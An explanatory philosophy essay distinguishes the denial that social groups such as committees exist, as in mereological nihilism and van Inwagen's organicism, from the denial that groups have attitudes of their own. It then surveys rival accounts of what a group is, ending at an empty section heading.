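# Denying That Groups Exist and Denying That Groups Have Attitudes

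## What is the difference between denying groups and denying their attitudes?

Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what the social world consists of, including money, borders and laws as well as groups such as committees, teams and firms. Two of its questions are whether groups exist as things in addition to their members, and whether they have minds of any kind, so that a firm could believe something or a parliament intend something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* treats these questions as separate, and philosophers have answered no to each. Denying groups means saying that there are no such things as committees, teams or firms, while denying group attitudes means saying that groups, even if they exist, have no beliefs, desires, goals or intentions of their own.

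Denying that groups exist is a minority view. Mason (2018), in *Social metaphysics*, calls it common ground that many social groups exist and says the disagreement is about what they are, such as sets of their members or structured wholes. Far more philosophers deny that groups have attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, the dominant picture in certain Anglo-American and European circles is that only individual minds or brains have beliefs and intentions, although a growing number of philosophers take group belief seriously.

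Ritchie (2015), in *The Metaphysics of Social Groups*, a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, separates organised groups such as courts and clubs from groups such as women or racial groups, which she takes to be social kinds. Unlike a court, which has a procedure for reaching a verdict, women as a whole have no procedure for deciding anything, so the dispute over whether groups have attitudes mostly concerns organised groups.

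### One sentence, two ways to fail

Suppose a newspaper reports that a committee wants to delay a vote. Even if every quotation in the report is accurate, this claim could fail to be true in two ways. There may be no committee, only some people who meet. Or the committee may exist but not want anything, because only its members have wants.

Someone who denies groups thinks "The committee wants more money" is untrue because there is no committee, just as "The ghost in the attic wants company" is untrue because there is no ghost. Someone who denies group attitudes accepts that the committee exists but thinks it wants nothing, like a water tank.

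Different considerations are relevant to each denial. Whether a committee exists depends on when several things make up one thing, a question that also arises for ships and tables, while whether it wants anything depends on what a thing must be like, or must do, to have a mind. Much of what people say about groups has nothing to do with minds. In *Social Mereology*, Hawley takes a committee to be a large material object with people among its parts, and describes a book group that fits into a kitchen, is loud enough to wake a baby and has prestige in its village. A group with no attitudes could have all these features.

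### Denying the committee

The dispute is about composition, the relation between some things and the one further object they make up. Bricks compose a wall, for example, and organs and bones compose a dog. An object with no parts other than itself is called a simple. The usual candidates are the fundamental particles of physics, though Sheehy (2006), in *The Reality of Social Groups*, also mentions selves and souls.

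Mereological nihilists hold that no object is composed of parts. In their view there are only simples, which have no parts, some arranged in the manner of a wall and others in the manner of a dog. Committees do not exist on this view, and neither do walls, dogs or, unless persons are themselves simples, committee members. Sheehy, who defends groups as material things, argues that nihilism cannot show that individuals are real and groups are not, because if only simples exist, talk of individuals is as much a fiction as talk of groups.

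In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen argues that several things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, so the only composite objects are living organisms. Philosophers call this view organicism. On this view, Ana and Ben, who sit on the committee, exist because they are organisms. But what they and their five colleagues do together is not itself a life, so the seven of them compose nothing and the committee does not exist. Organicism also denies that the chairs they sit on exist.

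"Organicism" also has an older and nearly opposite use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers who wanted a science of society compared societies to things that scientists already studied, including organisms. An organicist in this social sense likens a nation to a living body and its citizens to organs or cells, and so tends to treat groups as more significant than other people do. A writer who took the analogy literally and thought the nation was alive could even apply van Inwagen's test and conclude that the nation exists. In debates about composition, though, "organicism" means van Inwagen's view, which denies that committees and nations exist.

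Someone who denies that a committee exists can still say a good deal about its members. A plurality is several things spoken of together, such as "the members", without a further object that contains them, such as "the committee". Sheehy's example is a heap of stones. One can say that the stones stand in pile-like relations to each other without claiming that a pile also exists.

Pluralities also have features that their individual members lack. If forty protesters surrounded a building, no single protester surrounded it. "Surrounded the building" is therefore a collective predicate, one that is true of several things together but not of each. Perry (1922) made a similar distinction in *Is There a Social Mind?*. He used "class" for individuals of whom the same thing is true, and "whole" for an aggregation of which something is true that is not true of the individuals. He did not assume that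 finding a whole settled whether there was a social mind. A philosopher who denies that groups exist will agree with Perry that something can be true of the protesters together without being true of each, but will deny that there is an additional thing, the group, that surrounded the building.

### Denying what the committee wants

An attitude is a state that either represents how things are, like the belief that the budget is short, or aims at how they should be, like the desire to delay a vote. A group agent is a group said to form attitudes and act on them as one agent. A typical candidate is a board that votes to close a factory and then has its managers close it. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defends group-agent realism, the view that some groups literally are agents with attitudes of their own.

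Their opponents raise several different objections. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is real or a fiction. Elsewhere Moen denies that treating a group as an agent helps predict or explain its behaviour, but does not dispute that people may be right to hold some groups responsible. Robert Rupert doubts that the mental states of groups would cause anything that the mental states of individuals do not already cause. Kirk Ludwig reads sentences about group belief as shorthand for the dealings of individuals, some of whom act as proxies for others.

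None of these arguments requires denying that the committee exists. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting explicitly gives groups and individuals equal status as entities, but still concludes that a group cannot be an agent in its own right.

The questions of whether groups exist and whether they have attitudes combine to give four positions. If there are no groups, then no group wants anything, so for those who deny groups, the second question becomes whether several people can hold an attitude *together*.

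| Position | Who holds it, or could | "The committee wants to delay the vote" |
|---|---|---|
| Groups exist and have attitudes | List and Pettit | Can be literally true: there is a committee, and the desire is its own |
| Groups exist and have no attitudes of their own | Ludwig, Rupert, Moen | There is a committee, but it wants nothing; at best the sentence is a loose report about people |
| No groups, but people hold some attitudes together | An organicist who accepts joint attitudes | No committee exists, but "the members together want to delay the vote" can be true |
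| No groups, and no attitudes held together | An organicist who accepts only each person's own attitudes | No committee exists; the most that can be true is that Ana wants a delay, that Ben wants one, and so on |

People can plausibly want something together without being a group. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, distinguishes plural agents, such as "we who nailed up that board", from collective agents, which last. Two neighbours may jointly and intentionally nail up a board and then go home, and it would be odd to insist that an organisation began with the first nail and dissolved with the last. Stoutland believes in both kinds of social agent, but someone who denies groups could accept his plural agents and reject the lasting ones.

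The philosophers of action John Searle and Michael Bratman show how much people can do together without a group mind. Searle imagines people in a park who run for shelter when it starts to rain, and then a troupe of actors who make the same movements as part of a play. Each person in the park has an intention of the form "I am running to the shelter". The actors have intentions of the form "we intend to do this". Searle thinks no sum of I-intentions can add up to a we-intention, but he still locates we-intentions wholly in individual brains.

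Bratman explains joint intention in more ordinary terms. You and I share an intention to wash the dishes when each of us intends that we wash them, each intends this to come about because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. If I insist on one brand of detergent and you insist on another, our plans don't fit and we don't share the intention. We can describe Bratman's pattern as a single intention that two people hold together or as several individual intentions with the right links between them. The first description fits the third row of the table. An organicist in the fourth row could also accept the pattern under the second description.

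### Reduction is not denial

People who say that a committee is "nothing but its members" may be denying that the committee or its attitudes exist, or they may be explaining what these consist in. A reductionist about attitudes says that the committee does want to delay the vote, and that its wanting to do so consists in what the members want. Similarly, physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules without denying that the gas has a temperature. Sheehy describes reductionists about groups as accepting that groups exist while holding that facts about individuals capture every truth about groups. Eliminativists about groups, by contrast, say that there are literally no groups and that the category belongs to a false theory.

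Ludwig is a borderline case. His paraphrases can make the newspaper's sentence true, which resembles reduction. But a paraphrase can also remove a sentence's apparent subject. "The average family has 1.8 children" is true, though no family has 1.8 children. Ludwig uses his paraphrases of group belief in much the same way, to keep the sentences without accepting group minds, so he belongs in the table among those who deny group attitudes.

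The simplest reduction is the summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Margaret Gilbert, who named the account, has argued that the members' beliefs are not enough. If every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of the others, few people would say that *the department* believes it.

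A more complex version therefore adds that the members must know that most of them share the belief. Gilbert thinks this version is still too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her objection with a company whose dress-code committee and telephone committee have the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others agree. The dress-code committee may well believe this while the telephone committee has no view on the matter, yet the complex account implies that both committees believe it. Angelo Corlett has criticised such examples and defended a simple summative account, but most theorists agree with Gilbert.

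The summative account also seems too strict. A group of politicians may vote for a ban that none of them privately favours, because their constituents insist on it, and observers will still say that the group supports the ban.

If Gilbert is right, nobody can find out what a committee wants by counting how many of its members want it. This does not yet favour either side of the dispute about attitudes. List and Pettit can say that the committee's desire is its own, since it is not a tally of the members' desires. Someone who denies group attitudes can say that the committee has no desire, since the members' desires do not add up to one. A reductionist can look for a subtler pattern among the members, perhaps one like Bratman's. People who make either denial can also be fictionalists, who say that the newspaper's sentence is false if taken literally but keep using it because it is useful.

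### Where to put Quinton

The literature does not always distinguish these positions. In *Social Objects*, Quinton (1976) wrote that talk of the mental states of groups is "plainly metaphorical". Although this much-cited remark is about mental states, Ritchie classes it as a denial that groups exist. Her survey gives three motives for denying that groups exist: puzzles about composition, the rejection of the idea that races are biological kinds, and methodological individualism, the programme of explaining social events through the beliefs and actions of individuals.

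Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, uses the same remark differently, taking it as a denial that groups literally have attitudes. He argues against the view that people speak metaphorically when they ascribe agency to a group.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a third classification, treating Quinton as a summativist, for whom "the committee wants a delay" is a short way of saying that most members want one. This reduces the committee's attitude to its members' attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the word "metaphorical", since the same article uses metaphor only for the view that such sentences are strictly false. The two can be reconciled if Quinton meant that the sentence misdescribes the group but conveys a truth about its members, as "the kettle is singing" conveys a truth about steam.

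In *Against Atomic Individualism in Plural Subject Theory*, Williams also lists Quinton among the summativists, and adds that on such accounts groups "don't really exist as anything other than a combination of individuals". This moves from a claim about how to analyse talk of groups to a claim about what exists. But the quoted words deny only that groups are something more than combinations of people. They don't deny that groups exist, just as saying that a wall is only bricks and mortar doesn't deny that the wall exists.

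Pettit's use of the remark is better, because calling a committee's wants metaphorical does not cast doubt on the committee's existence, just as calling the sea's anger metaphorical does not cast doubt on the sea's. Other evidence about Quinton's position also supports this reading. Hawley cites his address as part of the debates of the 1970s, when the view that groups are wholes with people as their parts was most popular. She cites it for the debate in general, along with work by reductionists, so the citation does not prove that he held that view. But it fits a philosopher who accepted that social objects exist and wanted to explain what they are. Quinton most likely believed that committees exist but that only their members want anything.

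## Why would anyone hold that there are no groups?

People who deny that committees exist usually do so because of how they answer a question about objects in general, and few object to committees in particular. The question is when some things compose something, and it applies to bricks and cats as much as to people. Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, calls it the special composition question. If the answer is "never", or "only when they make up a living organism", then there are no committees.

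### When do some things compose something?

By van Inwagen's definition, some things compose an object if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the object shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves. Van Inwagen asks when things compose something or, more vividly, what an omnipotent being would have to do to them to get them to compose something.

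Van Inwagen rejects the obvious suggestion that objects compose something when they touch, because of what it implies about people. When two people shake hands, he thinks, no new object comes into existence that is shaped like the pair and perishes when they let go. He admits that he cannot derive this from a more plausible premise. But he points out that anyone who disagrees must say whether the same object comes back into existence at the next handshake, and whether it also exists when one person's elbow touches the other's knee. Contact would also be a poor test for committees, since their members may meet only by telephone.

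Some philosophers answer that things always compose something, however scattered they are. On that view the members of a committee compose an object, but so do any five strangers. *More van Inwagen* (2001), a teaching handout, sets out van Inwagen's argument against this view. The atoms that composed you ten years ago still exist, though none of them is part of you now. If things always compose something, those atoms compose something today, and van Inwagen argues that they must compose the same object for as long as they all exist. They would then still compose you, which they don't. One can avoid this conclusion by allowing that the same atoms may compose two objects at once, one that lasts as long as the atoms do and another that exists only while they are suitably arranged.

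### Applying "never" and "only in a living thing"

Nihilists hold that things never compose anything, except in the trivial case of a single thing, which composes itself because philosophers count every object as a part of itself. Van Inwagen holds that things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them (*Material Beings*, quoted in Wilson 1999, *Biological Individuality*). By "a life" he means the individual life of a biological organism, which he describes as an "unimaginably complex self-maintaining storm of atoms". He leaves it to biology to say exactly which events are lives.

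Suppose a town council has a parks committee of five. Nihilists believe only in simples, which are things without parts. Organicists believe in the five members but deny that they compose a sixth thing, because reading reports, arguing and voting do not constitute another life with its own metabolism.

Organicists require an actual life, so it is not enough for them that a committee resembles an organism in some ways. A committee can outlast all its original members by replacing them, much as a cat outlasts its atoms. Wilson notes that van Inwagen himself explains organisms by analogy with a club that is arranged like a metabolism.

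An ant colony is harder to classify. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called colonies "superorganisms". In a passage quoted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, he compared the queen to an egg and the castes to the tissues of an animal body. *Revising the Superorganism* lists the reasons for treating such colonies as biological individuals. They act as a unit, they do not dissolve or merge once formed, they develop instead of assembling from solitary insects, and in some species the colony itself reproduces.

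Experiments have added evidence of coordination. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, imitated a predator by removing ants from colonies that were looking for a new home. When they took ants from inside the nest, the colony evacuated, but when they took ants from the edge of the area the scouts were exploring, it withdrew into the nest. The researchers conclude that the colony reacts much as a single organism would.

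For organicists, the question is whether the ants' activity constitutes a further life, beyond the lives of the individual ants. Each ant's being alive does not rule this out, since organicists accept that cats exist even though a cat's cells are alive too. The removal experiment cannot settle the question, because office staff would also leave if there were danger inside the building and stay in if the danger were outside. Development and reproduction are better evidence, and they distinguish the colony from the parks committee, which did not grow from an egg and does not reproduce.

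Biology may not settle the question either. Wilson describes *Nanomia cara*, a sea creature that looks and swims like a jellyfish but develops as a colony of budding units, some of which swim while others feed. Each swimming unit has its own nervous system, though nerve tracts connect the units. Wilson argues that counting lives does not help here, because nobody has said what counts as one life.

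Olson (2021), in *What Is the Problem of Biological Individuality?*, adds that participants in the usual debate ask whether the colony is an organism and so assume that there is a colony to classify, when there may be only ants. He recommends asking instead under what conditions smaller things compose an organism, as van Inwagen does. An organicist could say that the ants compose an organism and still deny that the parks committee exists.

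### Simplicity

In *Against Parthood*, Sider (2013) defends nihilism by asking the reader to picture three particles in a triangle. His opponents believe in a fourth thing that has the three particles as parts. Both sides agree about the mass, charge and position of every particle, so Sider thinks that denying the fourth thing is no more absurd than denying that a smirk exists in addition to a smirking face.

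1. Our observations would be the same whether or not particles ever compose anything.
2. Physics can predict those observations with laws about simples alone, so a fundamental theory does not need the notion of a part.
3. If two fundamental theories fit the evidence equally well, the one with fewer undefined notions is more likely to be true, other things being equal.
4. So a theory without parts, and therefore without composite objects, is more likely to be true.

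Sider supports the third step with an example from physics. Newton's laws of motion do not use the idea that something is in the same absolute place now as it was a minute ago. Philosophers of physics generally agree that even if Newton's mechanics had been right, it would have been more reasonable to believe in a spacetime without absolute places. Sider's explanation is that absolute places are structure the laws do not need, and he thinks the same is true of parthood.

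He puts less weight on the fact that nihilists believe in fewer objects. Tallant (2013), in *Against mereological nihilism*, explains why that would be a bad argument for them. If fewer objects were better, we should prefer a rival theory on which the world is the only object and has no parts.

Tallant also attacks the second step. Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which absorb circularly polarised light differently. To predict what the light will do, a physicist has to mention either the molecules or simples arranged in a left-handed or right-handed way. Nihilists therefore seem to have replaced one notion with another without reducing the total. Brenner (2015), in *Mereological Nihilism and the Special Arrangement Question*, replies that people who believe in molecules need the notion of arrangement too, since the atoms of a left-handed molecule are arranged in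 a left-handed way. If so, nihilists still need one notion fewer.

In *Mereological Nihilism and Theoretical Unification*, Brenner offers another argument from simplicity. People who believe in composite objects must also accept principles about how wholes relate to their parts, for example that a whole is located where its parts are and weighs as much as they do together. He thinks these principles have no further explanation. Nihilists don't need to explain why a committee is always where its members are, because they don't believe in the committee or its members.

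Sider's argument counts against committees only because it counts against everything with parts. He restricts the third step to fundamental theories, and doubts that a smaller vocabulary is evidence that a theory in economics or biology is true. "Committee" is not a basic notion in physics, so by Sider's standard a philosopher who believed in tables and cats would gain nothing from giving up committees. Organicists cannot use the argument either because, as Sider observes, van Inwagen still believes in some composite objects and so still needs the notion of a part.

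### Puzzles about members

Another motive for denying composite objects is to escape some old puzzles. Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen’s Material Beings*, describes an antique car that has lost a wheel and whose owner attaches a new one. Cars can gain wheels, so the old three-wheeled car now seems to have four. But everything except the new wheel is still there, unchanged, and there is also good reason to think that this is the old car. The old car cannot be both the four-wheeled object and the part of it that excludes the new wheel. If there are no cars, the puzzle does not arise.

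A similar problem can arise for the parks committee. In April it has four members and a vacancy, and in June Eva takes the fifth seat. Committees can gain members, so the same committee now seems to have five. But the four original members are still there, and if they composed the committee in April, perhaps they still do. This is less troubling for committees than for cars, because the council's rules determine who belongs. The four are not a separate committee within the larger one, and someone who believes in committees can deny that they compose anything once Eva joins.

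The puzzle of the statue and its clay is more serious for groups. A sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday and shapes it into a statue on Tuesday. The lump is older than the statue and would survive being squashed, but the statue would not. So they seem to be two things, though they share the same clay and the same space. Now suppose the five members of the parks committee are also a quiz team. The council abolishes the committee, and the team goes on playing. So the committee and the team were two groups, even though they had the same five members. Whenever the five met, two objects with the same parts were apparently in the same place.

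An organicist can say that only the five people were in the chairs and that two descriptions were true of them, just as one person can be both a baker and a goalkeeper. Nihilists can say much the same about simples. Sider agrees that nihilism resolves such puzzles, but he says that the theory that objects have parts spread out in time as well as in space resolves them just as well, and that theory accepts composite objects.

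Brenner thinks that avoiding puzzles is at best a practical reason to accept nihilism, since it does not show that nihilism is true. Thomasson, in *The Ontology of Social Groups*, says that we should go on believing in committees and teams while we work the puzzles out.

Nolan has a different worry, that the puzzles come back in ordinary conversation. A landscape gardener who signed a contract with the spring committee may want to know whether the June committee owes him money. Telling him that, strictly speaking, there are no committees wouldn't help. The organicist needs an answer in everyday terms, and people who believe in committees can probably give the same answer.

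### If groups explain nothing

Some philosophers have taken methodological individualism as a reason to deny that groups exist. They argue that if individuals explain everything that happens in society, then groups explain nothing, and we should not believe in things that explain nothing.

Even if individuals do explain everything, it doesn't follow that there are no groups. A historian might explain a traffic jam entirely by the drivers' decisions, but it would be odd to conclude that there was no jam. Thomasson makes the same point about the Supreme Court. Social scientists may never need to mention the Court in their explanations, but she sees that as little reason to deny that it exists.

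The rule that we should not believe in what explains nothing works well for ghosts. If noises in the attic were our only reason to believe in a ghost, and the pipes turn out to explain the noises, we have no reason left. People believe in the parks committee because the council set it up and it meets on Thursdays, not because it was the best explanation of something. If the committee consists in what its members do under the council's rules, an explanation that mentions only the members does not compete with the committee the way the pipes compete with the ghost. The individualist also cannot appeal to Sider's principle about simplicity, because Sider limits it to fundamental theories.

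### "People arranged committee-wise"

Someone who denies that there are tables still has to explain why people can safely put their cups down. Van Inwagen's answer is that there are things arranged table-wise, which hold up cups as well as a table would but do not compose one. He also thinks that ordinary people speak truly when they say there are two chairs in the next room, much as an astronomer can truly say that the sun has moved behind the trees.

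For organicists, the equivalent is that there are people arranged committee-wise. Nihilists don't believe in people, so they have to say that there are simples arranged person-wise, which are in turn arranged committee-wise. A government made up of committees would need another layer.

Tallant objects that nihilists cannot say when such sentences are true. One natural suggestion is that simples are arranged cat-wise if they behave as they would if they composed a cat, but this explanation uses the word "cat". Tallant argues that people gave that word its meaning by pointing at cats, and that if there have never been any cats, the pointing failed and the word has no settled meaning. Saul Kripke similarly said that since there are no unicorns, we cannot say under what circumstances there would have been any.

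Brenner answers that the objection proves too much. Tallant does not believe in unicorns, yet there are drawings of unicorns. If the word "unicorn" is meaningful enough for us to recognise those drawings, it should be meaningful enough to use in "arranged unicorn-wise". Brenner also denies that nihilists need a single formula that covers tables, pigs and baseballs. They can point to a table, or to the plans for one, and say "arranged like *this*".

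His main reply, which seems right, is that everyone needs phrases like "arranged table-wise". People who believe in tables think that some pieces of wood compose a table *because* they are arranged table-wise. Suppose God decreed that some atoms that had composed nothing would now compose a dog. The decree wouldn't move the atoms, so they would be arranged the same way before and after it. So if Tallant's question about what "arranged dog-wise" means raises a difficulty, people who believe in dogs face it too.

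Committees are in any case an easier example than cats. Tallant allows that we can understand a word for a thing that has never existed if the thing is defined by its function. His example is the "hele-pault", a machine that flies like a helicopter and fires missiles like a catapult. There are none, but we know what would count as one. "Committee" is much more like "hele-pault" than like "cat". As a first attempt, we could say that people are arranged committee-wise if someone with the authority to do so has given them a matter to consider together, and there are rules for how they meet and decide. This definition needs refinement, but it does not use the word "committee".

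To explain what it is for people to be arranged committee-wise, the organicist appeals to authority, which often belongs to another group. If a council appointed the parks committee, for example, the organicist must also explain what it is for people to be arranged council-wise. That may require explaining a parliament and a constitution, but presumably the explanation ends with individuals who accept certain rules and act on them.

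The organicist is better placed here than the nihilist. Roles and rules explain how people must be arranged for a sentence about a committee to be acceptable, but this explanation assumes that there are people. Tallant treats "person" the same way as "cat", so the nihilist has to answer his objection before explaining committees. The organicist doesn't have to, because he believes in people. Noonan, in *The Challenge to Nihilism*, also directs the challenge at near-nihilists such as van Inwagen. It does apply to them for tables and stones, but they have an answer available for committees.

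A good answer may undermine their views, though. Tallant asks us to suppose that things are arranged F-wise exactly when we would ordinarily say there is an F. Why not conclude that this arrangement is all it takes for there to be an F? Nihilists need an independent reason to resist this conclusion, such as Sider's argument from simplicity, and organicists need their own reason for thinking that only living things have parts.

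### Thomasson's gloves

Thomasson thinks that this is all it takes. Words such as "team", "union" and "subcommittee" have what she calls application conditions, the conditions under which a word applies to something. If the conditions for "committee" are met, there is a committee. She illustrates this with what she calls the worst magic trick in the world, in which a magician puts a left glove and a matching right glove into a hat and pulls out a pair of gloves. The two matching gloves are all it takes to have a pair.

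Committees come into existence in the same unremarkable way. At a department meeting, the chair nominates three people to a new climate committee, they accept, and the department now has a climate committee. Thomasson is answering philosophers such as Nikk Effingham, who finds it strange that people could create a thing by uttering a few phrases. She points out that the words create a committee only when the right person says them in the right setting, and that forming many groups takes much more, such as a vote or years of living and struggling together.

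She uses the same idea against arguments from simplicity. If someone accepts that the chair made the nominations and that the three people agreed, they have accepted everything that a climate committee requires. Leaving out "so there is a climate committee" does not make their theory simpler, because it only avoids a word.

Brenner disagrees. He considers Thomasson's parallel claim that if things are arranged table-wise, it follows from the meanings of the words that there is a table. He replies that someone who says how some things are arranged has not mentioned any table, and that a nihilist can reject the inference without misunderstanding anything. Olson argues similarly that, given two cells, we can never infer by logic alone that there is a third thing that has them as parts.

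The two sides are closer on committees than this suggests. Thomasson grants that no new object appears at the department meeting if "object" means something cohesive that moves about on its own. Van Inwagen would agree that the chair can truly say there is now a climate committee. Olson insists that a molecule is something over and above its atoms, but he allows that "there is a crowd" may be only a loose way of saying that people are crowded together. If "there is a committee" can be understood in the same way, an organicist can accept Thomasson's sentence and still deny that the three members compose a fourth thing.

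Thomasson is surely right that the department has a climate committee, in the sense its members would have in mind if they asked whether it had one. But her argument does not show that the committee is something in addition to the people on it, with those people as parts. Whether the argument shows that groups exist therefore depends largely on whether a committee has to be such a thing.

### Effects, theories and common sense

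Ritchie observes that groups such as teams and committees seem to play an important role in the world. One argument for their existence is that they have effects. The parks committee closed the playground, and something that does not exist cannot close a playground. An organicist will reply that the five members closed it together by voting as the rules allowed, and that no additional thing was needed.

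Another argument for groups is that they are indispensable to our best theories. In an interview on the podcast Elucidations, Ritchie says that if a theory is true, the things it posits exist, and that she believes in teams and committees but not in ghosts. Thomasson adds that we constantly refer to groups in daily life, for instance to work out our obligations. The strength of this argument depends on how much of our talk about groups the organicist can paraphrase. "The committee met on Thursday" is easy enough to restate in terms of people. "The committee has changed its mind twice since 1950" is harder, because it may be about three sets of people who never met. Until someone paraphrases sentences like that, indispensability is a better argument for groups than the appeal to their effects.

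The last argument is that common sense accepts groups. Sider replies to this kind of objection that ordinary evidence does not favour composite objects over suitably arranged particles. Van Inwagen denies that he contradicts common sense. Their replies are not specific to groups, so if they fail for tables, they will fail for committees too.

### What else would have to go

Sider's list of things that do not exist includes persons, animals, planets, telephones and cities. Tallant makes fun of this at the end of his paper by signing off as the collection of simples arranged him-wise.

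Organicism lets us say that a group's members exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*, van Inwagen accepts it because he thinks it is the best answer to the special composition question of the answers that allow for one's own existence. But it also implies that the members' chairs and brains do not exist, since these are neither organisms nor simples. Van Inwagen accepts that there are no brains, and uses this to solve one puzzle about brain removal.

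So neither view will suit a philosopher who thinks that people and tables exist but committees don't. Of the arguments above, only the one from methodological individualism is specifically about groups, and it does not show that they don't exist.

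## Does rejecting composite objects remove groups on every account of what a group is?

Neither organicists nor nihilists believe that the five people on the parks committee compose a sixth thing. To conclude that there is no committee, they also need the premise that a committee would have to be a thing composed of people.

The same gap appears in arguments about tables. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nihilism implies that there are no ordinary objects only "together with" the assumption that such objects would be composite. Pierce (2024), in *An Exploration and Defence of Non-Eliminative Mereological Nihilism*, remarks that philosophers rarely state this assumption. That is understandable for tables, since it is hard to think what else a table could be, but there are several rival accounts of what a committee is. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, sorts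 them into monism, on which a group is fundamentally one thing, and pluralism, on which it is many. Most philosophers who write about groups are monists.

Hawley says that this debate is more about which things groups are than about what exists. Her opponents typically accept that there are people in the book group, that there is a set of those people, and that the people compose an object. They disagree about which of these is the book group. An organicist denies that the people compose an object, but can still consider whether the book group is the people or the set.

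Two facts about clubs are hard to explain on most of the candidate accounts. Suppose the members of a chess club in April are Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. In June Dev leaves and Eva joins, and it is still the same club. Suppose also that the town has a nature club that always has exactly the same members as the chess club. Ana seems to belong to two clubs. An account of groups should allow for both facts or explain why they only seem to be facts.

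### Wholes with people as parts

On Hawley's own account, a group is a material object with people among its parts. If she is right, the extra premise is true, and both nihilists and organicists must deny that groups exist. Nihilists reject all composite objects, and organicists reject any that is not a living organism, such as one made up of four chess players. Hanschmann, in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, also takes families, rock bands and pick-up basketball teams to be composite wholes, so his account has the same consequence.

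Hawley's view went out of fashion after David-Hillel Ruben attacked it in 1983. One objection is that, because a part of a part is a part of the whole, if the singer Simon Le Bon is part of the band Duran Duran, then so is his nose. Hawley accepts this. The nose is still not a *member* of the band, because being a member takes more than being a part, and how much more depends on the group. For example, the Institute of Philosophy in London admits whole university departments as members, but under its regulations the philosophers in those departments are not thereby members too.

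Ruben also objected that the Red Cross can be located at its headquarters at night, when nobody is there. Hawley replies that a woman can owe tax or have a vote in a place where she isn't, and nobody concludes that the woman and the taxpayer are two objects.

The change of members in June is no problem for Hawley, since clubs can gain and lose parts just as dogs and mountains do. The nature club is harder to explain because it has the same members as the chess club. She could say that the clubs are two objects with all the same parts, as many philosophers say about the statue and the clay. She prefers to say that the chess club *is* the nature club, one object in two roles. For most of 2015 Boris Johnson was both Mayor of London and a member of parliament, and he answered questions in the London Assembly *as Mayor*, not as an MP. In the same way, one object might meet as the chess club on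 Mondays and as the nature club on Tuesdays. So Ana is wrong, strictly speaking, to say that she belongs to two clubs, though she does belong to something with two roles.

### Sets

A set is a collection that mathematicians treat as a single thing, and its members determine which set it is. The chess club cannot be the set of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, because Eva can join the club but that set can never gain a member. On Nikk Effingham's more elaborate proposal, as Hawley summarises it, groups are sets of ordered pairs that involve times, people and possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone).

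It may help to picture a register with a page for every moment of every possible history, each page listing the members at that moment. The register never changes, but the page for April lists Dev and the page for July lists Eva, and a change of members requires nothing more. The two clubs' registers match on every page of the actual history. But Eva might have joined only the nature club, so the registers differ on some page of another possible history, and there are therefore two clubs. The method fails only for groups that could not have differed in membership. Hawley suggests that committees might be like this if the rules reserve their seats for the holders of certain offices.

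On the usual view, the members of a set are not parts of it. If so, organicists can believe in Effingham's sets, and therefore in clubs. Nihilists, unlike organicists, have no people to put in the register, so they would have to list simples arranged person-wise instead.

The account is unappealing whatever one thinks about composition. The register covers every possible history, so it presumably exists whether or not anybody founds the club. It is also hard to see how a register could be in a kitchen or wake a baby.

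### Structures and embodiments

Katherine Ritchie holds that a group is a realised structure. Pagano's example is a baseball team, whose structure has positions such as pitcher and catcher, connected by relations such as *pitches to* and *returns to*. When people occupy the positions and stand in the right relations, there is a team. If Dev was the chess club's treasurer, Eva can take over his position, and the club goes on. The two clubs can have the same members and still be different groups because their structures differ. For example, one might have a tournament captain and the other a keeper of the bird list.

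Pagano thinks this second answer is less secure than it looks. To tell the Boston Red Sox from another baseball team with the same players, we have to mention things outside the team, such as its league. Ritchie recognises relations to such things and calls them external structure. But Pagano argues that if a team is a single unified thing, the relations inside it should distinguish it from other teams. Pagano does not regard this objection as decisive, and it probably isn't, because the relations that unite the players may differ from those that make them this particular team.

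Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, handles both facts with two kinds of whole. A *rigid embodiment* is some objects standing in some relation, such as a married couple, which is John and Mary in the relation of being married. A *variable embodiment* takes the form of different rigid embodiments at different times, as a family does when children are born. The chess club is a variable embodiment, so it can include Dev in April and Eva in July. The two clubs are distinct because, at any given time, the same people are related in different ways in each.

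Fine also allows a group to change its structure, which Ritchie's original theory did not. He imagines a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to reorganise itself radically every year. Ritchie's later work allows for changes of structure too, and so does *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2024), as does anyone else who thinks a company can survive a merger.

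These accounts handle changing and shared members best, but it is unclear whether an organicist can accept them. Fine says that a group has its members as parts, but he uses "part" for any constituent, and thinks that even a set's members are parts of it. Lasagni says that organised members "materially constitute" a group. Constitution is supposed to be the relation a lump of clay has to a statue, and it is unclear whether constituting a group is a way of composing one.

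Hawley finds two ways to read a similar proposal by Frank Hindriks. On one reading, the people first compose an object, their *sum*, which then constitutes the group, as a lump constitutes a statue. Organicists must reject this because they don't believe the sum exists. On the other reading, the people constitute the group directly. If they are also its only parts, they compose it by van Inwagen's definition, even if we call the relation constitution.

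An organicist who wanted to keep the group would have to say that the people constitute it without being parts of it. Organicism allows this, because it restricts only which things have parts. But the group would then apparently be an object with no parts, and few organicists would want that. Van Inwagen does not believe that a handshake brings a new object into existence, and it would be even stranger for four people to bring a partless object into existence by adopting a set of rules.

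### Nothing but the members

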